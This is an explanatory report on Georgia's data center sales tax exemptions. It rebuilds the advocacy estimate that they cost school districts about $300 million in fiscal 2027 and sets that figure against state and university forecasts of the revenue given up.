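# What Georgia's data center tax breaks cost its public schools

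## How the tax breaks work and how they reach school budgets

Georgia exempts large data centers from sales tax on computers and on much of the machinery that keeps them running. In October 2026 Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks public subsidies to companies, estimated that the exemption would cost the state's school districts roughly $300 million in the fiscal year from July 2026 to June 2027. The estimate appeared in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (2026), a story from the education news outlet The 74.

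The industry rejects it. Christy Tarallo, who handles state government affairs in the Southeast for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied in a letter printed in *AJC readers write* (2026) that an estimate of potential revenue is not a documented cut to classrooms. Judging between the two sides requires knowing which taxes the exemption removes and which of those pay for schools.

### What a data center buys, and how often

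A data center houses servers, the computers that store data and run software for remote users. The largest are called hyperscale data centers, and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI are building them across Georgia. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) estimated that the state had 63 active data centers in December 2025, with 35 under construction and 249 announced, most of them around Atlanta. The University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government conducted this study of the data center tax exemption for the state's auditors.

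Servers and their racks often cost more than building the data center itself, and owners typically replace them every three to five years as processors get faster, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Hardee, Hill and Shepherd, 2022), an earlier study from the same institute. Good Jobs First puts the replacement cycle at two to five years, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

Sales tax matters so much to data centers because they replace their most expensive equipment several times a decade, and without an exemption they would owe tax each time. A company that builds a warehouse, by contrast, pays sales tax on the materials and fittings and then has little left to buy. Hardee and colleagues gave the example of a large data center that spends $200 million a year on new servers. The tax break saves it as much as $8 million a year in state sales tax alone.

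That figure is based on the state sales tax rate of 4%. Local sales taxes add to this, usually in steps of one cent on the dollar. *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408 (LC 59 0253)* (Griffin and Dunn, 2026), a revenue estimate from the state auditor and the director of the governor's budget office, puts the average local rate across Georgia at 3.49% in January 2026. A matching use tax applies the same rates to goods that a company buys elsewhere and uses in Georgia. Without the use tax there would be little to exempt, because essentially all the servers in the 2022 study came from manufacturers outside the state.

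### The data center exemption

Lawmakers created the data center exemption in 2018 to attract data centers and well-paid jobs. Justice and Shepherd found that 34 data centers were using the exemption or had applied for it by 2025. The exemption removes both state and local sales tax, which matters a good deal for schools.

The Georgia Department of Revenue's *High-Technology Data Center Equipment* is the rule that puts the statute into practice. It exempts servers and other computer equipment, as well as the equipment and materials that power, cool, connect and protect them, such as backup generators, cooling towers, batteries, switching gear, routers, cabling and software. It does not exempt real property, which includes land, buildings and any fixture that the owner intends to leave in place permanently. Equipment and fixtures can be hard to tell apart, and the rule's suggested test is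 whether removal would significantly damage the building.

Many data centers rent out capacity, and a tenant with a contract of at least 36 months can also buy its own servers tax-free. The owner and tenant each need a certificate from the department, and the owner has to get one first.

To qualify, the owner must spend a minimum amount and create a minimum number of jobs, depending on the county's population. Owners who obtained their certificates before May 9, 2022 are still subject to older minimums.

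| County population | Jobs | Investment | Jobs (certificate before May 9, 2022) | Investment (certificate before May 9, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50,000 | 25 | $250 million | 20 | $250 million |
| 30,001 to 50,000 | 10 | $75 million | 20 | $150 million |
| 30,000 or fewer | 5 | $25 million | 20 | $100 million |

A job counts if the employee works at least 30 hours a week in the county on matters directly related to the data center and earns at least 110% of the county's average wage. Jobs with tenants and tenants' spending also count. The spending total may include the cost of the tax-free servers and the building, although the building gets no exemption.

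Hyperscale projects easily meet the spending requirement. OpenAI's Project Camellia in coastal Effingham County is a $20 billion development, 80 times the highest threshold in the table. The conditions for the exemption also don't limit how much a certified owner can buy. A center that needs 25 jobs and $250 million to qualify can buy billions of dollars' worth of equipment under the same certificate.

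The owner has seven years to meet the threshold but can get the tax break before meeting it. The department issues the certificate once it decides that the owner will more likely than not meet the threshold, and purchases are exempt from tax from the start date the owner chose. If the owner falls short, the department revokes the certificate and the owner owes all the exempted tax, with interest. The owner is also liable for the tax on a tenant's purchases if the tenant loses its certificate only because the owner lost theirs. The department may require a bond in advance, but the bond can't exceed $20 million, which is small compared with the tax on a large center's equipment.

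The seven-year limit applies only to the test, so an owner whose period began in July 2018 can keep buying tax-free for thirteen and a half years, until the end of 2031. The rule requires the seven-year period to finish by December 31, 2031, so it must begin by the end of 2024. An owner who applies today would apparently have to choose a start date in the past. The rule seems to allow this, since it sets terms for owners who apply after May 2022 but whose period started earlier.

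The exemption ends on December 31, 2031, under the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1291* (2022), which set the present terms. The act repeals the exemption's paragraph the next day. The department's rule gives the same end date, and Griffin and Dunn give the same repeal date, January 1, 2032. Justice and Shepherd give 2033 in both their history of the law and their table of thresholds, but the statute does not support that date. Two more years of the exemption would be expensive. Griffin and Dunn's note puts exempt purchases in 2031 at about $22 billion, and the 4% state tax on that amount would be about $880 million.

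### The computer equipment exemption

Data centers can also use an older tax break. Since 2001 Georgia has exempted companies in listed high-technology industries from state and local sales tax on computer equipment if they buy at least $15 million of it in a year. Companies do not have to construct a building or add jobs to qualify for this computer equipment exemption, but they apply for a certificate each calendar year. The exemption does not cover employees' laptops and phones, off-the-shelf software, or the generators and cooling equipment that the data center exemption covers.

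Since January 2024, a company has had to pay 10% of the normal tax on its first $15 million of purchases, which comes to $60,000 in state tax. Anything it buys beyond that is tax-free. The exemption expires on December 31, 2028, three years before the data center exemption.

*Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia* (Tagami, 2026) reported that only 17 businesses qualified for the older computer equipment exemption in 2025. Data centers generally prefer the exemption written for them because it covers more kinds of equipment, starts with the first dollar and lasts longer. But Griffin and Dunn estimate that 82.4% of the equipment that data centers buy under their own exemption would also qualify under the older one. If lawmakers had repealed only the data center exemption, Georgia would have recovered the tax on less than a fifth of those purchases until the end of 2028.

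Both exemptions were still in force in late November 2026, and they overlap. The uncollected tax on a center's servers is nearly the same under either one, but how much the state could recover by repealing one depends on what happens to the other.

### Where Georgia's schools get their money

Georgia has 181 public school districts with 1.7 million students. Their funding totaled $32.3 billion in 2024, according to Young and Kanso's *Passing the Buck*, an analysis from the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. The state supplied 40% (about $12.9 billion), local sources supplied 48% (about $15.5 billion), and most of the rest was federal.

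Georgia distributes state money to school districts mainly through the Quality Basic Education (QBE) formula, which dates from 1985. The formula calculates an amount for each district, based mainly on enrollment, then subtracts what the district is expected to contribute from its own property tax. Poorer districts also get equalization grants, which bring their funding closer to that of wealthier districts. The fiscal 2027 budget includes about $1.2 billion for these grants. Governor Brian Kemp's proposal for that year gave public schools a total of $14.2 billion, $532.6 million more than before (Young, 2026, *Overview*). The money comes from the state's general fund, which receives both state income tax and state sales tax.

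Property tax is the largest local source of school funding. It brought districts $11.1 billion in 2024, which was 34% of all school funding and 72% of what districts raised locally. About $6.7 billion of that came from homes, and the remaining $4.4 billion came from commercial, industrial, agricultural and utility property. In 2026 the legislature capped how much districts can collect in property taxes, so they now have less room to increase this revenue.

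Districts also raise money through the education special purpose local option sales tax, or E-SPLOST. Local voters approve this one-cent tax for a limited period, and it pays for school buildings and equipment, not teachers' salaries. It is part of the remaining 28% of local revenue, roughly $4.3 billion in 2024, which includes everything districts raise outside the property tax. E-SPLOST is a modest source of revenue statewide, but it can be the main source of money for a district that wants to build a school.

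### From a tax-free server to a school budget

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers for a data center in a county where voters have approved an E-SPLOST. Without either exemption, the 4% state tax would bring $40 million into the general fund, and the one-cent E-SPLOST would bring $10 million to the local schools. At the average local rate of 3.49%, which includes the E-SPLOST, other local taxes would raise another $24.9 million for purposes such as county and city services. The data center exemption reduces all of these amounts to zero.

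If the company replaces the servers at the same price every three to five years, schools could lose another $10 million in E-SPLOST revenue each time, or between $2 million and $3.3 million for each year of the servers' life. This estimate assumes that without the exemption, the company would have bought the same servers in Georgia and paid the tax. Some companies might have built in another state instead, leaving Georgia with no purchase to tax.

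On that assumption, every $100 of exempt purchases costs a school construction fund $1, because E-SPLOST revenue goes directly to school districts. This loss falls only on the place where the data center is located, so counties that attract several data centers forgo the most E-SPLOST revenue.

The $40 million is harder to trace because state sales tax goes into the general fund, and no part of it is reserved for schools. A district with the same students earns the same amount under the QBE formula whether or not Georgia taxes servers. Tarallo relies on this to answer the Good Jobs First estimate, arguing that the cost does not fall on classrooms because Georgia has fully funded the formula for seven straight years.

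That is a good reply to the claim that the exemption has pushed school funding below what the formula requires. It is a weaker reply to the claim that schools could have had more, because lawmakers decide what the formula covers and how generously. The state can fully fund the formula while paying a smaller share of what schools actually cost. Its share of K-12 costs fell from 51% in 2014 to 40% in 2024. Young and Kanso estimate that changes in state policy now leave districts with $2.4 billion a year in costs that the state would once have paid. The largest part, $1.5 billion, is the increase since 2010 in what districts pay for the health insurance of bus drivers, nurses, custodians and other staff. Another part is student transportation, for which the state historically paid 49% of the cost and plans to pay about 28% in fiscal 2027.

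More sales tax revenue would have made it easier to close such gaps, but the debates of 2026 give some reason to doubt that lawmakers would have used it that way. Tagami reported that leading Republicans who talked of ending the tax breaks wanted to use the money to cut the state income tax. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democrat who won the governorship in November, put data center tax breaks "on the table" while looking for ways to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. A House proposal that Young and Kanso describe would have turned state sales tax from data centers into grants for counties, cities and school systems, but those grants were meant to replace part of the revenue they would have lost from the same proposal's cuts to property taxes on homes.

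The two amounts in the example are different kinds of loss. The $10 million would have belonged to the local schools by law. The legislature would have decided how to spend the $40 million. Schools would have been one large recipient among several, and their share could have gone to districts anywhere in the state. Adding state and local losses together therefore requires an assumption about how much of the state money schools would have received.

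### Property tax deals are separate

Neither sales tax exemption affects the property tax, through which schools stand to gain from a data center. The land, the building and the equipment inside it can all add to a district's tax base. But local development authorities often agree to reduce a project's property tax for a set number of years, a deal known as an abatement. They negotiate abatements county by county, while the sales tax exemptions apply statewide and don't require consent from the district that loses the revenue.

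| Source of school money | Sales tax exemptions | Property tax abatements |
|---|---|---|
| State funds, mainly through QBE | Indirect: less money in the general fund | No direct reduction |
| Local property tax | No direct reduction | Direct: lower bills for the agreed years |
| E-SPLOST | Direct: one cent per dollar of exempt purchases | None |

A company may agree to make fixed payments on a schedule instead of paying ordinary property tax. Effingham County's development authority made such an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Daily Signal's *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes*, the company will pay the county's schools $3.5 million in 2027, and the yearly payment will rise to $39 million by 2032. The same project can therefore bring a district new property tax money while reducing its E-SPLOST revenue.

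The Good Jobs First figure of $300 million covers only sales tax. Anthony Elmo, who works on education issues for the group, called it a likely undercount because local authorities sometimes negotiate further exemptions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* (2026) reported that Microsoft, which had received tens of millions of dollars in property tax relief from local agencies in Georgia over the years, announced in January 2026 that it would no longer seek local tax breaks.

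## What the October 2026 report estimated

Good Jobs First estimated that the exemption will cost school districts statewide roughly $300 million this fiscal year, and that combined losses of local sales tax could reach $645 million in the same year, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The group's estimates for individual districts include losses of $35.5 million in Gwinnett County, about $18 million in Cobb County and $3.6 million in Newton County.

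State figures suggest that most of the $645 million would have gone to counties, cities and other local purposes, and the $300 million is probably part of the state tax revenue that no law sets aside for schools. Readers could easily take the $645 million for a second, larger loss to schools, because the newspaper mentioned it while describing the sales taxes that districts collect for construction. The newspaper published the results without the calculation, so the reading given here depends on rebuilding the numbers from public sources.

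### Who made the estimate

Greg LeRoy, who had worked against plant closings since the mid-1980s, founded Good Jobs First in Washington in 1998, according to the group's own history. The group runs Subsidy Tracker, a database of federal, state and local subsidies to companies. In 2015 the magazine State Tax Notes praised the group for helping to win a national accounting rule that requires states and most local governments to report the revenue they lose to economic development tax breaks.

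The group says it supports economic development as long as it brings jobs that raise working families' living standards and leaves enough money for public services, but it campaigns against many of the subsidies it tracks. UCLA IRLE's *Tracking Corporate Subsidies, Exposing Misconduct, Winning Better Deals* (2026), a notice for a workshop that one of the group's directors led, says the group aims to end "wasteful corporate subsidies". ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks* called the group liberal-leaning and long skeptical of economic development incentives.

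Its recommendations in other states strongly suggest that it wants data center exemptions repealed. *Data center tax breaks cost Ohio schools* (Halbert, 2026) reports that it and the think tank Policy Matters Ohio asked lawmakers to end that state's exemption permanently and recover revenue from existing agreements. In Missouri, it called for repeal and for the state to replace, dollar for dollar, the school revenue lost to the exemption, according to KCUR's *Data center tax breaks will cost Missouri schools $2.3 billion* (2026). Both reports came out in the weeks after the Georgia one.

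The group that produced this large estimate of what one exemption costs wants these exemptions ended, which is a reason to check the estimate but not to dismiss it. The main input seems to come from University of Georgia researchers who were working for the state's auditors, so any slant would probably be in the assumptions.

### Rebuilding the two totals

This is a reconstruction, and Good Jobs First may have calculated its totals differently. The reconstruction starts with Justice and Shepherd's forecast that the data center exemption will cost Georgia $761.6 million in state tax in fiscal 2027. Good Jobs First evidently knew their work, since its report cites University of Georgia research on how much construction would have happened anyway. At the state rate of 4%, the forecast implies about $19.0 billion of exempt purchases that year.

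Local taxes on $19.0 billion of purchases would come to $664 million at Griffin and Dunn's average rate of 3.49%. That is about 3% more than $645 million, which would require an average of 3.39%.

School construction taxes alone can't plausibly account for that total. An E-SPLOST takes one cent on the dollar, or about $190 million on purchases of $19.0 billion. Losing $645 million in E-SPLOST revenue would require $64.5 billion of exempt purchases in one year. The state tax on those purchases would be about $2.6 billion, more than three times the university's forecast.

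The $300 million equals 39.4% of the forecast loss of state tax. This is where the state budget probably comes in. If schools normally receive close to 40% of what the state spends from its own revenue, Good Jobs First could have multiplied the lost tax by that share. The governor's proposal of $14.2 billion for public schools would make up 39.4% of a budget of about $36 billion, which is roughly the size of Georgia's. (The state also happens to supply 40% of school funding, but that is a different ratio and plays no part here.)

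| Amount, fiscal 2027 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt purchases | $761.6 million ÷ 4% | $19.0 billion |
| All local sales taxes | $19.0 billion × 3.39% | $645 million |
| E-SPLOST, included in the line above | $19.0 billion × 1% | $190 million |
| Schools' assumed share of state tax | $761.6 million × 39.4% | $300 million |

The evidence is better for the local total than for the school total. Griffin and Dunn's local rate comes from outside the calculation and gives a figure within 3% of the published number. The $300 million school total is harder to check because some choice of school share would produce almost any total. The only test is whether 39.4% is a believable share for schools.

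The Ohio report makes the reconstruction more credible. Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026) multiplied the nearly $1.6 billion in state tax that Ohio did not collect in 2025 by schools' share of the last state budget, which came to about $374 million. That figure excludes local sales tax. A similar calculation in Georgia would produce a school total from state tax and a separate total for local tax, which is what the newspaper printed. Ohio's share is only about 23%, but it covers just district-run schools, not charter schools or private-school scholarships.

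### What the totals include

On this reading, the totals do not overlap, because one counts state tax and the other counts local tax. They add up to $945 million, but that sum would not measure the loss to schools, since about $455 million of it is local tax for other purposes.

Schools would have a claim on some of the $645 million. If every data center is in a place with an E-SPLOST, districts lose about $190 million for buildings and equipment in addition to the assumed $300 million in state money, for a total of $490 million. The headline figure therefore seems to leave out the E-SPLOST revenue, the most defensible part of the loss.

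The $300 million probably does not include the $190 million in E-SPLOST money. If it did, the schools' share of state tax would be only $110 million, or 14% of the forecast. That is far too low for a state that proposed to spend $14.2 billion on public schools, unless Good Jobs First deliberately counted only part of the state money.

The estimate also appears to charge tax on every exempt purchase. Justice and Shepherd found that 70% of data center construction would have happened without the exemption, a finding the Georgia report repeats. The other 30% would not have been built, so the state could not have taxed it. The total also doesn't seem to subtract the new tax revenue that data centers bring in. Justice and Shepherd expect the construction and operations brought about by the exemption to add $58.9 million to state revenue in fiscal 2027, which lowers the net loss to $702.6 million.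 Schools' 39.4% share of that net loss would be $277 million.

The estimated loss to schools depends heavily on the cost forecast used. The governor's budget office expects a far higher cost, $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026), and using that figure would produce a much larger estimated loss.

The $300 million is measured against a Georgia that taxes all of these purchases, with neither the data center exemption nor the older computer equipment exemption. Griffin and Dunn estimate that if only the data center exemption ended, 82.4% of the equipment would stay tax-free under the older law. Georgia would then collect about $134 million of the forecast state tax in fiscal 2027, and the schools' share would be about $53 million.

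The $300 million figure may still be right as a measure of what the state gives up on data centers, but schools would get back only slightly more than a sixth of that if lawmakers repealed the 2018 law.

### How the loss divides among districts

Good Jobs First seems to have divided the $300 million by student numbers or state funding, not by where data centers are. Justice and Shepherd place most of Georgia's data centers in the metropolitan Atlanta counties of Fulton, Douglas, Fayette, Walton and Cobb. Gwinnett is not on that list, but it has the state's largest school district, and its estimated loss is nearly twice Cobb's.

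Dividing the losses by where the equipment is bought would give odd results. If the $35.5 million were E-SPLOST revenue, companies would have to buy $3.55 billion of exempt equipment in Gwinnett in a single year, or 19% of all the purchases the forecast implies for Georgia.

A split by student numbers fits much better. Dividing $300 million by Georgia's 1.7 million students gives about $176 each. At that rate, Gwinnett's loss corresponds to about 201,000 students, Cobb's to 102,000 and Newton's to 20,000. Those are roughly the three districts' enrollments, although Gwinnett's is somewhat smaller. A split by state funding might account for the difference, since the QBE formula gives more per student to districts with less taxable property. Halbert wrote that the Ohio report also lists a loss for every district and describes it as a loss of state funding.

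If this is right, Newton's $3.6 million loss depends mostly on the size of its school district and very little on the data centers in Newton County. A district with no data center within fifty miles would lose about as much per student. Many districts must have smaller losses than Newton, since the average across Georgia's 181 districts is about $1.7 million, and the newspaper presented its range as covering only some districts.

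The E-SPLOST losses would vary considerably by county. With an E-SPLOST in force, a $1 billion purchase of servers in Newton County would cost the local schools $10 million, nearly three times their share of the statewide estimate. For parents and school boards, the amount of equipment their county's data centers buy is a better guide to local losses than the county's share of that estimate.

### Would lawmakers have spent the money on schools?

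If the reconstruction is correct, the $300 million estimate depends on a guess that lawmakers would have divided the extra tax revenue in the same way as the rest of the budget, with close to 40% going to schools.

A proportional share is a reasonable starting assumption. Nobody can observe what the legislature would have done with money it never had, and using a proportional share at least avoids picking a convenient number. Georgia's schools could also use the money, which would cover an eighth of the $2.4 billion in yearly costs that Young and Kanso estimate the state has shifted to districts.

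An average share is a poor guide to how lawmakers would spend additional revenue. More sales tax revenue doesn't raise what districts earn under the QBE formula, so to spend more on schools, lawmakers would have to make the formula more generous, pay for something outside it such as buses, or increase grants. They could also leave school funding unchanged and spend all of the money elsewhere.

Schools would also have had to compete with tax cuts for funding. *Georgia General Assembly Proposes Bills to Curb Sales Tax Exemptions* (2026), an advisory from the tax group at the law firm Alston & Bird, linked that year's bills to an effort to balance the budget and pay for property tax relief and income tax cuts.

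Each ten percentage points of the share that schools are assumed to receive adds about $76 million to their estimated loss. If schools had received 20% of the recovered state tax, their loss of state money would be $152 million. If lawmakers had used all of it to cut taxes, schools would have lost only the E-SPLOST revenue, up to $190 million.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution wrote that Georgia's districts "will give up" the $300 million. Policy Matters Ohio's report describes its own estimate as potential revenue, which would have been available to schools if the state had distributed the tax in its usual proportions. The Ohio wording is more accurate for the Georgia figure too, because that figure is the schools' proportional share of forgone state tax, not a loss that districts could find in their accounts.

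Even if the estimate is right, the amount is modest next to what Georgia spends on schools. It equals about 2% of the $14.2 billion that the governor proposed for fiscal 2027, and less than 1% of the $32.3 billion that schools received from all sources in 2024. An extra $176 per student would help most districts, but it would not transform their budgets. That might change as the cost grows. Justice and Shepherd expect it to reach $866.7 million a year in state tax by 2030, and schools' part would be about $341 million if their assumed share stayed the same.

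### Reactions in Georgia

The Georgia Department of Education declined to comment on the report, and the Gwinnett district did not respond to calls or emails. A spokesperson for the Cobb district told the newspaper, "We have not seen impacts on our schools from data centers."

Cobb's answer and the estimate can both be true. If $18 million is the district's notional share of state revenue, no line in its budget would show the loss, so Cobb's answer doesn't show that the exemption costs the district nothing.

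Heather Tolley-Bauer, a Cobb parent who co-founded a watchdog group on school funding, took the report more seriously. She said people hear a lot about data centers' energy and water use but much less about what their tax breaks mean for schools. She added that Cobb already has falling enrollment, growing property tax exemptions for older residents and other development deals, and that the state does not always fully fund the education mandates it passes.

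The newspaper wondered whether Cobb has enough data centers for this to matter, since one tracker counts only nine. The count makes no difference for a share of state tax, because a server in Fulton County costs the general fund as much as one in Cobb. It matters a great deal for the E-SPLOST, and there Cobb has more reason for concern than most counties, because Justice and Shepherd name it among the five counties with most of the state's centers.

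Daniel Kanso of the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute connected the report to the 2026 cap on property tax collections. He said tax relief for data centers becomes "an even bigger issue in many districts" when those districts cannot freely raise more from property taxes. His point applies most to the local part of the loss, which districts might otherwise have made up from property taxes.

Anthony Elmo of Good Jobs First said the estimate was an undercount because of local tax deals, and Amanda Kass, the group's research director, made the same argument about Missouri, KCUR reported. She said privacy rules had kept the group from getting many documents about other projects there.

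Elmo is right that the Georgia totals leave these deals out. It is harder to say whether the deals increase the overall loss, because a data center with an abatement may still pay more property tax than the land generated before. Counting only the discount would exaggerate the harm to a district that ends up with more money than it had.

He also warned that the long-term effect is hard to estimate because no one was prepared for the current pace of construction, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. A late-2025 forecast of server purchases may be out of date by the time a school board reads it.

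## State records and forecasts of the tax given up

Any estimate of what schools lose depends on an estimate of what data centers buy tax-free, and Georgia's estimates have changed sharply. In May 2025 the state expected its two exemptions to cost $327 million in state and local tax in fiscal 2026. Eight months later it expected about $2.5 billion. The reconstruction of the school estimate uses a University of Georgia series that falls between these two figures.

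### What a tax expenditure report measures

A tax expenditure is revenue that a government gives up through an exemption, deduction or credit. Economists call it an expenditure because the state could have collected the tax and given the company a grant of the same size. Georgia law requires a report listing these tax breaks and their value. Lawmakers vote on spending every year, but an exemption continues without a vote, so its cost is easy to overlook.

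The $327 million forecast appears in the *Georgia Tax Expenditure Report for FY 2026* (2025), which Georgia State University's Fiscal Research Center prepared and the state's audit department paid for.

The center values each exemption on its own and assumes that companies would buy the same things without it. Its figures therefore show the tax an exemption removes, not how much the state would collect after repealing it. A fiscal note, the revenue estimate that accompanies a bill, is meant to predict that amount and can account for companies that would leave or switch to another exemption.

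The report also estimates local losses, but it combines counties, cities, school districts and special districts in one figure. A school board can't use that figure to find its own loss, or even the loss to all of Georgia's schools.

### From $327 million to $2.5 billion

More than half of the May 2025 forecast was state tax, and about three-quarters of it came from the older computer equipment exemption.

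| May 2025 forecast, $ millions | FY 2024 | FY 2025 | FY 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center exemption, state tax | 36 | 41 | 46 |
| Data center exemption, local tax | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Computer equipment exemption, state tax | 107 | 119 | 131 |
| Computer equipment exemption, local tax | 91 | 101 | 111 |
| Total | 265 | 296 | 327 |

The next edition came out on January 15, 2026, according to Open Georgia, the state's website for financial documents. It raised the fiscal 2026 total by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). It also put the fiscal 2025 cost at more than $1 billion and projected that the cost would nearly triple by fiscal 2027.

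Good Jobs First gave the local part of the new forecast in a national report later in 2026. Georgia's local governments would lose $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026 and $1.4 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the group's announcement, reprinted in AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*. The rest of the forecast loss is state tax, about $1.4 billion for 2026 and $1.6 billion for 2027. By comparison, Georgia could raise about $1.2 billion by taxing groceries, according to *Legislature 101 following the money* (Lee, 2026).

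The state had already raised its forecasts once before a much larger revision. In April 2025 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the state's estimate for the data center exemption had grown from about $15 million to $36 million two editions later.

The January 2026 forecast appears to be the state's latest. Georgia usually publishes the report in January, so the next one is probably due in January 2027, halfway through the fiscal year that the school estimate covers.

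### The University of Georgia series

Justice and Shepherd counted only the state tax given up through the data center exemption. Their figures are far higher than those in the institute's 2022 study by Hardee and colleagues, which is available on Open Georgia.

| Forgone state tax, $ millions | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.2 | 18.3 |
| 2020 | 20.2 | 10.3 |
| 2022 | 32.2 | 226.9 |
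| 2024 | 44.2 | 450.6 |
| 2025 | 50.2 | 474.2 |
| 2026 | 56.2 | 625.1 |
| 2027 | 62.2 | 761.6 |
| 2030 | 80.1 | 866.7 |

The 2022 series rises by a constant $6.0 million a year. Its researchers had no usable tax records and worked from press releases, data center directories and interviews. For the 2025 study, the Department of Revenue supplied information on 34 data centers.

Even so, the newer series includes estimates and projections. Some companies had not filed their annual reports and others could still amend theirs, so the researchers used their own estimates of construction and equipment spending for some past years. The figures from 2025 onward are all projections based on applications and announced projects.

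The yearly loss is projected to more than triple between 2023 and 2027, then grow by only 14% over the next three years. That would be a sharp slowdown for a state with 249 announced data centers, although many of them may never open.

State documents differ on whether these figures are for fiscal or calendar years. The auditor's summary of Justice and Shepherd's study labels the $474.2 million as fiscal 2025, while the fiscal notes treat the series as calendar years. A fiscal year covers half of each of two calendar years, so if the figures are for calendar years, the state would lose $693 million in fiscal 2027, not $761.6 million.

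The fiscal notes estimate exempt purchases at $15.6 billion in 2026 and separate new construction from replacement. Griffin and Dunn (2026), in *Fiscal Note Senate Bill 410 (LC 59 0263)*, assume that existing data centers will hold $34.0 billion of exempt equipment by July 2026 and replace a fifth of it every year, at prices rising 4.4% a year. About 37% of the purchases in 2026 would be replacements.

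The replacement rate came from industry sources, and an outside estimate supports it. The Tax Foundation, a research group, found that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers and saving a quick tax buck*).

### How much of the gap remains

The $2.5 billion covers state and local tax under both exemptions, so a fair comparison requires adding local tax and the computer equipment exemption to the university's figures. The tax expenditure report's figures imply an average local rate of 3.39%, slightly below the 3.49% in the fiscal notes. For the computer equipment exemption, the May 2025 forecast is the only published breakdown used here.

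| $ millions | FY 2025 | FY 2026 | FY 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University series, state tax | 474 | 625 | 762 |
| Local tax at 3.39% | 402 | 530 | 645 |
| Computer equipment exemption, May 2025 forecast | 220 | 242 | 266 (extended at 10% growth) |
| Total on the same basis | 1,096 | 1,397 | 1,673 |
| January 2026 forecast | over 1,000 | about 2,500 | nearly 3,000 |
| Unexplained | little or none | about 1,100 | about 1,300 |

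The two sources agree reasonably well for fiscal 2025 but diverge after that. For fiscal 2026, about $1.1 billion (44%) of the official forecast remains unexplained. Treating the university's years as calendar years raises the unexplained amount to about $1.2 billion.

The extra money may come from the older exemption. In late January 2026 Lee wrote that taxing data center equipment would bring the state about $474 million, which matches the university's 2025 figure. Her grocery figure is well above the $996 million in the May 2025 report, so she was probably using the new edition. The $645 million of local tax in the October school report also matches the university's 2027 figure, calculated at the local rate in the tax expenditure report. Both matches suggest the January edition uses the university's numbers for the data center exemption.

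If it did, the computer equipment exemption must account for the other $1.3 billion or so in fiscal 2026, more than five times what the state had expected. That would require about $18 billion of purchases, an average of more than $1 billion for each of the 17 businesses that qualified in 2025. A few of the largest technology companies could spend that much, but it would be a huge change in a single year.

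Double counting could also explain most of the gap, but only if the state's forecasters changed their method between years. Most data center equipment qualifies under both exemptions, and counting it twice would add about $950 million in fiscal 2026. But the same mistake would have pushed the fiscal 2025 total to about $1.8 billion, and a total that high could not nearly triple and still stay below $3 billion in 2027.

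State officials continued to use the lower series after publishing the higher forecast. Richard Dunn, who directs the governor's budget office, co-signed fiscal notes based on the university's figures 11 days after the January release and again in March. In *Fiscal Note Senate Bill 410 (LC 59 0344S)*, Griffin and Dunn (2026) estimated that Georgia would collect at most $1.45 billion in state and local tax in fiscal 2028 if data centers lost both exemptions. That is about half of what the January forecast projected Georgia would give up in fiscal 2027.

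The March note counted only purchases under the data center exemption, even though the bill would also have barred data centers from the older one. It therefore left out any large purchases that data centers make under the older exemption. If other companies make those purchases instead, much of the $2.5 billion is not a data center subsidy. The university series is the safer basis for claims about the 2018 exemption because its method is public and it uses tax records at least in part.

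### Why the forecasts were too low

The obvious explanation is that nobody foresaw the construction boom. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that nearly 2,160 megawatts of data center capacity were under construction around Atlanta at the end of 2024, more than double the existing capacity. Artificial intelligence also made each data center more expensive to equip, because it needs specialized processors that cost more than ordinary ones.

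But the boom can't explain errors about years that were already over. The May 2025 report came out ten months after fiscal 2024 ended, and it put the state's loss from the data center exemption that fiscal year at $36 million. The university's figures imply about $340 million. The May report put the state tax lost to both exemptions together at $143 million, so counting purchases under the wrong exemption would not account for the difference.

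The May 2025 forecast seems to extrapolate from old information. The Fiscal Research Center took both estimates from a 2024 fiscal note, and they grow by roughly 10% to 14% a year. The center gave both estimates its top reliability grade, Class A, which it gives to data specific to the tax break and to Georgia taxpayers. The grade is based on the source of the data, not on how recent or complete they are.

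Slow filing probably made the state's information worse. A company can receive the exemption when it makes a purchase but report it much later, or amend an earlier report. In the meantime, the state has no tax payment to count. With an ordinary sales tax, monthly revenue would quickly show a surge in purchases.

Confidentiality rules kept outside researchers from noticing the growing loss. In 2022 so few companies had used the exemption that publishing even a combined total could have revealed information about individual taxpayers. The university therefore did not have the Department of Revenue's data in the years when the loss first became large. Its later study put the 2022 loss at seven times the earlier forecast for that year.

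These delays become a budget problem because of how the exemption is designed. LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) argued in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a national report from Good Jobs First, that such exemptions are virtually automatic because almost any modern data center meets thresholds written for smaller ones. They found no state that capped either a company's savings or the yearly total. Unlike a grant program, which stops when its money runs out, Georgia's exemption costs more with every purchase, and lawmakers may learn the total only afterward.

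Texas also raised its forecast for 2025, from $130 million to $1 billion. The watchdog's estimate of Georgia's loss was too low as well, because it used the state's own forecast. LeRoy and Tarczynska put the loss for 2025 at $296 million, less than a third of the later figure.

### What governments have to disclose

Georgia publishes more than many states about the revenue it loses to data center tax breaks. In 2025 it was one of only three states that regularly reported state and local losses separately, according to LeRoy and Tarczynska. A year later Good Jobs First found that 14 states did not disclose their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

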